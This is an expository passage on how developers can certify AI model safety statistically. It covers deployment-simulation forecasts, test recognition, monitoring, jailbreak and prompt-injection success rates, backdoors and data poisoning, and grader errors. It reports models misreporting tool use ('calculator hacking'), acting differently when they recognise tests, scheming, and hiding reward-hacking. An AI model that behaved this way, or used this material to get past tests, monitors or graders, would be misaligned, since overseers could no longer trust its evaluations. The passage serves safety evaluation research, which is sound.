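The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, fabricated facts and false claims about tool results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before any of them looked at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the two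 baselines described below, and those corrections were not blind.

The first baseline was OpenAI's existing evaluation, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It covered only disallowed content, such as harassment or advice on self-harm. In 13 cases, the rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). In three of their six misses, the difficult prompts predicted no change because they had drawn no extremist content from any of the models.

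A developer cannot know in advance which rates will change by that much. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation gave the right answer in 20 and the difficult prompts gave it in 16.

The forecasts of actual rates were informative but rough. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast at about 7 or 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

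The second baseline assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation did not beat it overall, since its forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). For calculator hacking, the old rate of 11 was off by a factor of only 3. The simulation adds little when a new model behaves much like the old one, but it did better on larger changes, where forecasts matter more. It gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9.

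### Where the errors came from

The researchers separated two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The users' messages then come from the right distribution, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, which it has since fixed. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

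That figure is the best available estimate of how much a change in users' messages matters between consecutive releases. It is far smaller than the worst-case factor of 50 because real shifts do not usually concentrate on the inputs where a model fails. But it comes from 20 behaviours and one pair of models in the same product. The researchers also say their results do not show robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

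Messages from a more distant population are less useful. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, but the errors for six behaviours linked to tool use and longer tasks were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

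Fresh data from the developer's own product also varies over time. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

Agents create a further problem because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model simulated the tools' replies. At first, a judge model picked the simulated session as the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood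 at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services.

Like any method based on sampling, this one has limited ability to measure rare behaviours. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

### Forecast errors and sampling margins

A certificate covers only one kind of error, the margin that comes from testing a finite sample. OpenAI's figures allow this margin to be compared with the total error. The GPT-5.4 forecasts came from about 200,000 replayed conversations, so the forecast for calculator hacking corresponds to about three cases. The table applies the exact binomial bound to several forecasts, with all rates given per 100,000 responses.

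| Behaviour | Forecast | 95% upper bound from the sample | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 3.9 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 15 | 32.1 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 44 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 141 | 322.3 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 21 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 215 | 206.8 |

The rate after release exceeded the bound for nine of the 20 behaviours. It should have done so for only about one if the replayed conversations had matched deployment. In two of the nine cases, the excess was under 10% and could be noise. For calculator hacking, the rate was nine times the bound.

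These bounds were valid for the simulated distribution but did not hold in deployment, because their margin covers only sampling error. For fabricated facts, the margin was only about 11%, but the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5. More data would have made the problem worse by shrinking the margin without reducing the other errors.

A developer could use its past forecasting errors to choose a safety factor. If its worst forecast so far was too low by a factor of 21, it could require the bound to be no more than 1/21 of the limit it wants. This would replace a guess about M with a record of past errors, but OpenAI has reported forecasts for only three releases. Even if releases were interchangeable, the next one would have a one-in-four chance of a larger error than any of those three. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a record of 19 releases.

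### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. This is a form of distribution shift, because requests that look like tests are common in the test data and rare in deployment. A test that finds no failures could then be evidence of little more than good behaviour on requests that look like tests.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish evaluations from real use, given the full record of each interaction.

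| Source of the interaction | Share labelled as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% |
| Conventional evaluations | 98.9% to 100% |

The conventional evaluations included tests of deception, coding tasks and mathematics problems. The model distinguished them from real conversations mostly by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Its success implies that the total variation distance between the evaluations and real conversations is at least about 93%. Adding that distance to a certified limit would give a limit above 93%, so the distance alone cannot support a useful guarantee.

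The researchers found signs that recognising a test might change a model's behaviour, though it need not. A monitor read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers and looked for thoughts about how someone would check or score its work. Such thoughts appeared in 62% of the tests for deceptive behaviour and 76% of the tests for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The monitor also rated how much these thoughts influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 51 in the deception tests, 73 in the cheating tests and under 0.1 in real use. These figures depend on the model writing down what affects it, which future models may do less reliably.

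Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues, and the near-identical rates of 5.1% and 5.4% are encouraging. But they show only that this model could not tell testing from deployment when asked. If a model's behaviour changes after testing, for whatever reason, no sample taken before release will reflect the change.

### Monitoring after release

Once the model is in use, a developer can sample from the deployment distribution itself. The developer then has to assume only that use in the near future will resemble current use, not that the test data do. It can therefore issue a certificate that expires. For example, it might certify the chatbot for one month and renew the certificate only if 4,000 fresh conversations pass the same test, with a 1% limit and δ at 5%.

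The renewal test would catch the problem in the drug story, since a model with a 5% harm rate has practically no chance of passing. It would also catch models that passed the first test by luck, because they have to pass again at every renewal. A model just over the limit has at most a 0.25% chance of passing twice in a row.

Requiring proof of safety each month can cause a safe model to lose its certificate. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5% fails about 2% of such tests, so it has roughly a one-in-five chance of losing its certificate over a year. Revoking the certificate only when there is proof of a violation would avoid most false alarms. But collecting less data would then make a model more likely to keep its certificate, just as the same rule at release would make it more likely to be deployed.

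The developer also has to decide beforehand what to do if a renewal fails. If the previous model is still available and known to be acceptable, the developer can switch back to it. If other businesses have built products on the new model, switching back may be slow and expensive, and the developer will be tempted to dispute the result. Announcing a fixed rule with the first certificate makes the result harder to dispute.

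Step 5 of Deployment Simulation shows the measurement in practice, though not revocation. It showed that the forecast for calculator hacking was wrong, and a certificate with a limit of 5 cases per 100,000 would have failed at that point. The researchers also searched some 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list, and found none. If their search catches anything that appears at least ten times, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, new kinds with a rate above about 3 in 100,000. The evidence for that assumption is thin, mainly that the same search, applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before release.

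A monitor covers only the conversations it has access to. The study excluded users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, as well as business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and software that calls the model directly. A certificate renewed on such a sample would provide no guarantee about the excluded uses, which include some of the most consequential.

Detection also takes time. Suppose the chatbot handles a million conversations a day and its harm rate rises to 1.5% just after a monthly test. By the next test, 30 days later, it will have given dangerous advice in 450,000 conversations. Daily tests would cut this to 15,000 but need 30 times as much grading. If each test had a 2% chance of a false alarm, daily testing would also raise one about every 50 days, unless the samples were larger. For rarer harms the delay is much longer. If one conversation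 in a million is harmful, a daily sample of 4,000 will take about 250 days on average to include one. An automatic grader could check every conversation, but its mistakes would far outnumber the real cases unless it were extremely accurate.

Revocation prevents only future harm. A few days' delay may be tolerable if the harm is bad advice that a patient can still correct. But if the model has already given someone working instructions for a biological weapon, that person still has them after the model is switched off. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot switch it off, because other people hold copies.

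## Users who search for failures

A person who wants instructions for a nerve agent looks for the model's weaknesses, trying one wording after another and keeping whichever works. In an ordinary distribution shift, the inputs change for reasons unrelated to those weaknesses. A certificate limits the average probability of harm, but this person cares about the worst case, the highest probability of harm on any single input. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to only one request in a billion. Its average harm rate is one in a billion, but an attacker who knows that request succeeds every time.

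No current system would meet a limit on the worst case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These are techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. If the constraint were that no input causes harm, "No Solution Found" would have been the right output for all of those systems. A more useful measure is the attacker's chance of success for a given amount of effort.

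### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a system's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 30,000. A program can send that many requests quickly unless the developer limits or bans the account.

By the same formula, a developer needs 299 clean conversations to certify a 1% limit on the failure rate. If the model fails at exactly that rate, a user who makes 299 independent attempts has a 95% chance of causing at least one failure. The certificate therefore gives little protection against anyone who can make as many attempts as the developer did. To certify that 10,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of causing any failure, the developer would need about 584,000 clean conversations.

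Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level by the eighth. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

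The rise is probably slower partly because some targets are much harder to break than others. If every request had a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 299 attempts at each would break 95% of them. If 1% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the average success rate would be the same, but repeated attempts would not help the attacker. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own success probability, uses a few attempts per request to estimate how these probabilities vary, and predicts the share of requests that would succeed within N attempts. A few attempts cannot distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries, so the prediction for large N depends heavily on the assumed distribution of these probabilities.

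### Fixed prompts and adaptive search

An attacker can also learn from each refusal. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using fixed prompts and a search that adapted to the model's answers. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

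| Model | Success rate of fixed prompts | Success rate of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 8.52% |
| Fable 5 | 0.04% | 5.02% |

The two columns use different units because the fixed test counted each of its six attempts per request, while the adaptive test counted a whole search as one attempt. But even if every fixed success involved a different request, the fixed prompts succeeded on only 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The adaptive search succeeded on at least 8 times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many for Fable 5. Most of its successes came within the first one or two rounds of revision.

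If a developer had treated the 46,956 fixed attempts on Fable 5 as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 0.05%. That bound would have been correct for fixed prompts but badly misleading about attackers, because the search achieved a rate about 90 times as high.

The absolute rates are less certain than the gap. Nobody checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale, and Franco left out the filters and monitoring that surround a deployed model, which would probably lower the rates. The rates also don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter harm. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, make the same point about their own adaptive tests, which found more failures than fixed prompts on every model with a baseline for comparison. They also found that changing the models that wrote and judged the tests changed which failures were found,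 so a success rate under attack depends on the attacker and judge as well as the model.

### Counting a whole campaign as one trial

A developer can define a trial as one attacker's entire campaign. For example, a chemistry graduate with two weeks, $1,000 and no inside information might try to obtain a complete set of instructions. The campaign counts as a single success or failure, however many messages the graduate sends. A second trial requires a new tester who knows nothing of the first one's results.

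The exact binomial bound then applies to campaigns. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 26% at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is at most 5% takes 59 failed campaigns, or 4,720 hours of work if each lasts 80 hours. A 5% rate would still mean 50 successes among 1,000 attackers, and the bound holds only if the testers are a random sample of the attackers. Developers cannot draw such a sample, so they have to argue that their testers are at least as capable as the attackers.

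Kaur extends the formula for the evidence in a clean result to failed campaigns. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign finds harm in a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns that find nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous change by this factor:

((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

For fixed prompts, each prompt is a trial. The table's last column assumes that the developer initially considered the two possibilities equally likely.

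| Test that found no harm | q₁ | q₀ | Odds of danger divided by | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,400 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 9 | 10% |
| 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 | 10% |
| 1 campaign | 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 | 12% |

One campaign that usually succeeds against dangerous models and rarely against acceptable ones provides about as much evidence as 4,400 fixed prompts. A campaign that succeeds almost as often against acceptable models provides very little evidence when it fails, even though its success rate against dangerous models is the same. If the two success rates, q₁ and q₀, were equal, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, and they do not describe any real test.

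To estimate q₁, a developer needs a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the harmful behaviour. One option is a version of the same model without its safety training. If ten campaigns against the control all succeed, q₁ is at least 74% with 95% confidence, provided the control is as easy to break as a dangerous release candidate. A control with no safeguards is probably easier to break, which would make the estimate of q₁ too high. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

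The other rate, q₀, is harder to estimate because the developer needs a model it already knows is acceptable. If the developer can only establish an upper limit on q₀, it can use that limit in the formula, which will then understate the evidence.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI reports running the same tests on four models, covering help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The first two results serve as something close to a positive control, so the tests' failure against the other two models is evidence of stronger safeguards. However, the tests excluded adaptive attacks, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview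 with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, who describes passing as a minimum standard.

A positive control also tests the grader. The methodology paper *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the automatic grader missed 21 of 85 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had labelled successful attacks. The samples from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successful attacks, so nobody could measure the grader's miss rate on those models.

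### Certifying the effort an attack takes

If almost any safeguard can eventually fail, a developer can instead try to show that breaking it takes more effort than most attackers will spend. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out such an argument for a hypothetical developer, together with researchers at AISI. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who attempt to cause large-scale harm. The argument has five steps:

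1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each member has completed after each amount of time.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost, which a separate team measures, and extends the results into a smooth curve.
4. An "uplift model" converts this extra time into an estimate of risk.
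5. The red team keeps working after release. If it finds that risk is heading above the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

The uplift model in step 4 is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards affect only p(t), by increasing the time attackers need to succeed. For example, suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and could get five a day without safeguards, so the work would take 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the work takes 80. If 30% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 80, the safeguards stop five-sixths of the attackers who would otherwise have finished. The developer then subtracts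 the risk that would exist without the AI system.

Only the red-team results and the measured cost of bans provide samples from which one could calculate a statistical bound. Experts judge whether the requests are representative, how many people will make an attempt, how long they will persist and how much damage they will do. Because the final risk estimate depends on these judgments, it has no δ. Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if the safeguards suddenly fail, but the simulations show only what follows from the experts' assumptions and add no evidence that the assumptions are true.

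A developer could put a confidence bound on the red-team step. If 59 testers were a random sample of attackers, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of attackers would need at least as long as the fastest tester did. This is the same calculation as in the 95/95 standard for nuclear safety. The safety case relies instead on the claim that the testers are more competent, on average, than novice attackers. That is a reasonable substitute for sampling, but it is a judgement with no known error rate.

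The effort needed to break safeguards can be measured, and it varies widely. Xander Davies of AISI reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that breaking them took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that the expert time needed for a biological jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A figure for one kind of harm or one model should therefore not be used for another.

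The required effort can also drop suddenly. One person may spend weeks finding a universal jailbreak and then publish it, so that everyone else needs only minutes to use it. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an estimate in hours of expert work may not apply to an attacker with similar software.

This is why the safety case includes continued testing and a deadline for corrections. In the example simulation, risk exceeded the threshold three months after the safeguards collapsed, which left time for a one-month response. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also say their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few answers, because an attacker could finish before the developer reacts.

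### Proofs for every input in a defined set

A robustness proof covers every input in a defined set, so it is the only approach here that needs no assumptions about how an attacker searches that set. Researchers have developed many such proofs for image classifiers. They classify many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and prove that no sufficiently small change to the original pixels can alter the most common result.

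Text has no direct equivalent, because a word can't change by 1%. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes this difficulty and aims for guarantees that hold when changes to the user's message stay within a fixed limit. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) write that existing certificates for language models rely on deleting words or on simple denoising, and that they have loose bounds and need a lot of computation. Their method gives tighter bounds against changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms.

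Such a set can be huge and still omit inputs an attacker could use. If each word in a 20-word request has five synonyms, the set contains 6²⁰, or about 3.7 million billion, versions of the request. But it doesn't include translations of the request, versions with the words in a different order, or longer conversations that contain it. A developer also needs a separate proof for each original request.

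SmoothLLM, a defence discussed in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), has a different kind of guarantee. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. The guarantee covers harmful requests followed by an added string, and it assumes that the string stops working once a certain number of its characters change. If the changes disable the attack in each copy with 80% probability, a majority of 11 copies will be safe about 98.8% of the time. The defence fails if the attack still works in most copies.

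That assumption suits attacks that depend on exact characters. Franco found that attacks that still worked on Anthropic's models mostly reframed the request, and that disguising its characters almost never worked. Proofs about small edits therefore mainly cover attacks that these models already resist. A developer can use such a proof for a narrow system whose inputs come from a fixed form, but a general chatbot accepts almost any text.

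### Attackers who corrupt the data

An attacker who can alter the held-out data can defeat the safety test. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) studies algorithms that replace a current policy, or rule for choosing actions, only if a test shows with high confidence that a new one is at least as good. The test applies importance weights to records of the current policy in use to estimate how well the new policy would have done, then uses a Hoeffding bound to allow for chance.

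In Ozisik and Thomas's study, an attacker adds fabricated records to the test data. Each fabricated record shows the best possible outcome after actions that the new policy is far more likely to take than the current one, so it gets an enormous weight. Ozisik and Thomas tried this in a simple grid game and a diabetes simulator, using 1,500 genuine records and a new policy that was worse than the current one. The worse policy almost never passed the test on the genuine records alone, but it passed almost every time when 49 fabricated records were added.

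The number 49 follows from the formula for the bound. If w is the largest possible weight, n the number of genuine records and k the number of fabricated ones, then:

increase in the average ≈ w × k / (n + k)

safety margin = w × √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k))

The size of w does not matter, since it appears in both lines. With 1,500 genuine records and δ at 5%, the increase first exceeds the margin when k is 49. A common variant of the test divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which usually makes its estimates more accurate. With this variant, a single fabricated record was enough, because its weight dominated the sum.

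Ozisik and Thomas proposed a fix called Panacea, which caps the weights. The user states how many records may be fabricated and how far they may raise the lower bound on performance, and Panacea calculates the cap. The best performance in the diabetes simulator is 1. With a permitted increase of 0.01, the variant that had failed after one fabricated record withstood 64, but with a permitted increase of 1, it again failed after one. A tighter cap gives more protection but makes the algorithm keep the current policy more often.

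The guarantee requires a correct upper bound on the number of corrupted records, and in the experiments Panacea received the exact number. Ozisik and Thomas suggest users could estimate this number from the known error rates of their data systems. That may work for accidental errors, but an attacker can corrupt every record they can reach.

The chatbot test needs a similar assumption. With 4,000 prompts and a 1% limit, the chatbot passes with at most 29 harmful answers. A model with a harm rate of 1.5% would produce about 60, so someone could make it pass by relabelling 31 as harmless, which is less than 0.8% of the sample. If the developer knows that at most ten labels are false, it can add ten to the observed number of harmful answers, which lowers the passing limit to 19. If 30 labels could be false, the chatbot could not pass even with no observed harmful answers.

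The test remains valid even if the training data are corrupted, because the proof makes no assumption about training. But an attacker could use such data to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a secret phrase appears. If the held-out data never contain the phrase, the model can pass with a correct certificate and still fail whenever the attacker uses it. AISI reported in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested this kind of data poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

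One defence splits the training data among separate models and takes a vote of their outputs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends this defence to text. Each altered example can affect only one model, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes. If 100 models vote 80 to 20, altering up to 29 examples cannot change the result. This guarantee also requires an upper bound on the number of altered examples, and each model learns from only a hundredth of the data.

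## Constraints that are hard to state or measure

Even if nobody attacks the model or tampers with the data, a safety test limits only the quantity the developer chose to measure. A Seldonian algorithm needs a constraint function g that the developer can estimate from individual samples. Thomas and colleagues let the user supply a formula for the estimate and define g as the formula's average value over all possible samples. In the chatbot example, the formula scores each conversation 1 or 0 and subtracts the 1% limit.

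The scores must be unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero. If the doctor overlooks a fifth of the dangerous answers, those errors all make the system look safer than it is, and a larger sample will not correct the bias.

### Recognising harm without knowing its cause

The main argument for this design is that users can define misbehaviour they don't know how to prevent. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that controls a robot, where nobody can tell from the weights whether the robot will injure someone, so a user cannot exclude the dangerous networks directly. But people can label logs of past behaviour that contain something undesirable, as UMass explains, and the algorithm needs nothing more from them. People can also recognise many harmful answers from language models without knowing how to prevent them.

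Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover behaviour the user never considered, and their insulin experiment shows how much the results depend on which constraint the user chooses. The original constraint covered only low blood sugar, and the new dosing formulas often increased the time the simulated patient spent with high blood sugar. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials. They checked the 27 options available to it and found that each would either have broken the new constraint or done worse on the main objective, so returning no solution was correct.

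Someone also has to settle the trade-offs, which Thomas and colleagues leave to the practitioner. For example, the practitioner must decide whether a slight increase in mildly low blood sugar is acceptable in return for a significant decrease in high blood sugar, and what numbers to put on "slight", "mildly" and "significant".

### Which harms fit a constraint

Some harms are much easier to turn into a constraint than others.

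| Kind of harm | Example | What a certificate could state |
|---|---|---|
| Countable outputs | Instructions for making an explosive | At most 0.1% of answers to these requests contain such instructions |
| Disputed judgements | Hateful jokes | Most members of a panel from this pool of raters would call at most 1% of answers hateful |
| Effects in the world | Help towards a biological weapon | The model multiplies novices' success on a safe substitute task by at most a stated factor |
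| Dispositions | A tendency to deceive | The model breaks a promise in at most 1% of scenarios of this type |

Countable outputs fit best, because the developer needs only a clear definition and a reliable grader.

When raters disagree, the harm rate depends on how the developer combines their answers. Suppose 30% of raters would call a joke hateful. With panels of three, the joke counts as hateful 22% of the time if at least two raters must object, and 66% if one objection is enough. A developer can certify a limit on either rate, but a person who rejects the rule or the choice of raters has no reason to accept that limit. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warn that the selection of annotators can quietly favour some perspectives.

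A model's outputs do not show their effects in the world. A dangerous answer may add nothing to what a web search would find, or the user may be unable to act on it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to measure "uplift", the extra harm that people can do with a model compared with existing tools. They recommend trials that compare the performance of people using ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people using the AI system. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it.

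Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed at a task unaided and 10 of another 100 succeed with AI. The ratio of success rates is 2, but a standard approximation gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.8. Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety, so a trial of this size could only just exclude it. If nobody succeeds unaided, the data put no upper limit on the ratio, and that outcome is most likely for the hardest and most dangerous tasks. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safe proxy tasks, and a certificate would cover only those. The proxy's relevance to weapons would remain an assumption, and δ would not include the chance that it is wrong.

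Dispositions are the hardest constraints to certify. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda, and reports behaviour consistent with it in controlled tests of frontier models. A developer can count broken promises in such tests, but researchers have not agreed on what counts as an independent trial of the disposition itself. If a model deceives people only in situations it classifies as unobserved, a thousand variations of a scenario it classifies as observed provide little more evidence than one trial.

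A positive control could at least show whether a test can detect a disposition. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits biases in reward models and hides that it does so, replicating an earlier model that four human teams had investigated in an auditing exercise. Researchers can use such models to measure how often an audit finds a planted disposition, although one that arose by itself might be harder to find.

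### How grader errors change the limit

Most large tests use an AI model as the grader, because people are too slow and expensive. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for its mistakes. Let c be the grader's catch rate, the share of harmful answers that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags. Then:

flagged rate = f + (c − f) × harm rate

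If the grader raises no false alarms, the harm rate equals the flagged rate divided by the share of harmful answers the grader catches. Suppose a developer certifies that the grader flags at most 0.1% of answers. The harm rate is then at most 0.125% if the grader catches 80% of harmful answers, but the limit rises to 0.5% if it catches only 20%.

Automatic graders vary widely in the share of harmful answers they catch. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four of them with the majority verdict of human raters on 596 answers. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, while three small general-purpose language models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. A flagged rate of 0.1% would mean an actual harm rate of about 0.103% with the best of these graders and 1.7% with the worst.

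The catch rate is also an estimate. If the grader flags 40 out of 50 answers that people have labelled harmful, the observed rate is 80%, but the lower 95% confidence bound is about 68%. Using that bound raises the limit on actual harm from 0.125% to 0.146%. The combined statement has only 90% confidence, because either bound could be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends intervals that include the uncertainty from both the test data and the human-labelled data.

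False alarms are a greater obstacle when the harm is rare. Suppose the grader catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and the developer wants to certify a harm rate of at most 0.1%. The grader would flag 1.079% of answers from a model at the limit, and 1% from a model that gives no harmful answers. To tell these two models apart, the developer would have to know the false-alarm rate to within 0.079 percentage points, which would take about 43,000 answers that people had labeled harmless. If people graded the test answers instead, 2,995 answers would be enough, provided none was harmful. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which an AI grader makes a test more powerful than human labels alone, and this grader falls far short of it. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, where false alarms matter much less.

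The developer can remove the false alarms by having people check every flagged answer, but this does not catch the harmful answers that the grader missed.

A catch rate measured on one model may be wrong for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues caution that length may not be the cause. In their own simulation of four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates still left some scores wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points.

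A careful developer would therefore measure the grader's catch rate on the candidate model's own harmful answers. But a safer candidate produces fewer of them. At a harm rate of 0.125%, people would have to read about 40,000 answers to find 50 harmful ones. Most developers will have to use harmful answers from other models and assume that the grader does equally well on the candidate's.

### One grader for training and testing

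That assumption is least plausible if the same grader helped to train the candidate, because training rewards whatever lowers the grader's score. The candidate can lower it by doing less harm or by doing harm that the grader doesn't detect.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time before safety training, and the grader catches 80% of them. Training lowers the harm rate to 0.5%, but the grader catches only 20% of the harmful answers that remain, because most are of a kind it misses. The flagged rate falls eightfold, from 0.8% to 0.1%, while actual harm only halves. A developer who used the old catch rate would report a limit of 0.125%, a quarter of the true harm rate.

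HC-RLHF is open to this error because the same learned cost model guides training and scores the answers in the safety test. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the test scores are unbiased estimates of g, but they define g as the cost model's average score. The proof does not connect that score to harm as people would judge it.

Testing on new prompts cannot reveal that a cost model underrates a certain kind of harm, because the model will underrate it on those prompts too. Adding more prompts makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error. New prompts do protect against choosing a candidate that did well on the training prompts by luck, since that luck does not carry over. The only outside check in the HC-RLHF experiments was a comparison by GPT models, which shows which of two models seems more harmless but does not establish a limit on how much harm either does.

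### Evidence that models learn to satisfy graders

Revising answers to satisfy a poor grader can make them worse. In an experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised its answers in response to complaints from an uninformed judge. After three rounds, the share of answers that passed fell from 85.1% to 68.3%. In a control condition without the judge's reports, the share ended at 89.9%. Acting on only the judge's most severe complaint reduced the damage by about 60%. The experiment changed the answers but not the model, so it doesn't show whether training produces a model that follows a bad grader.

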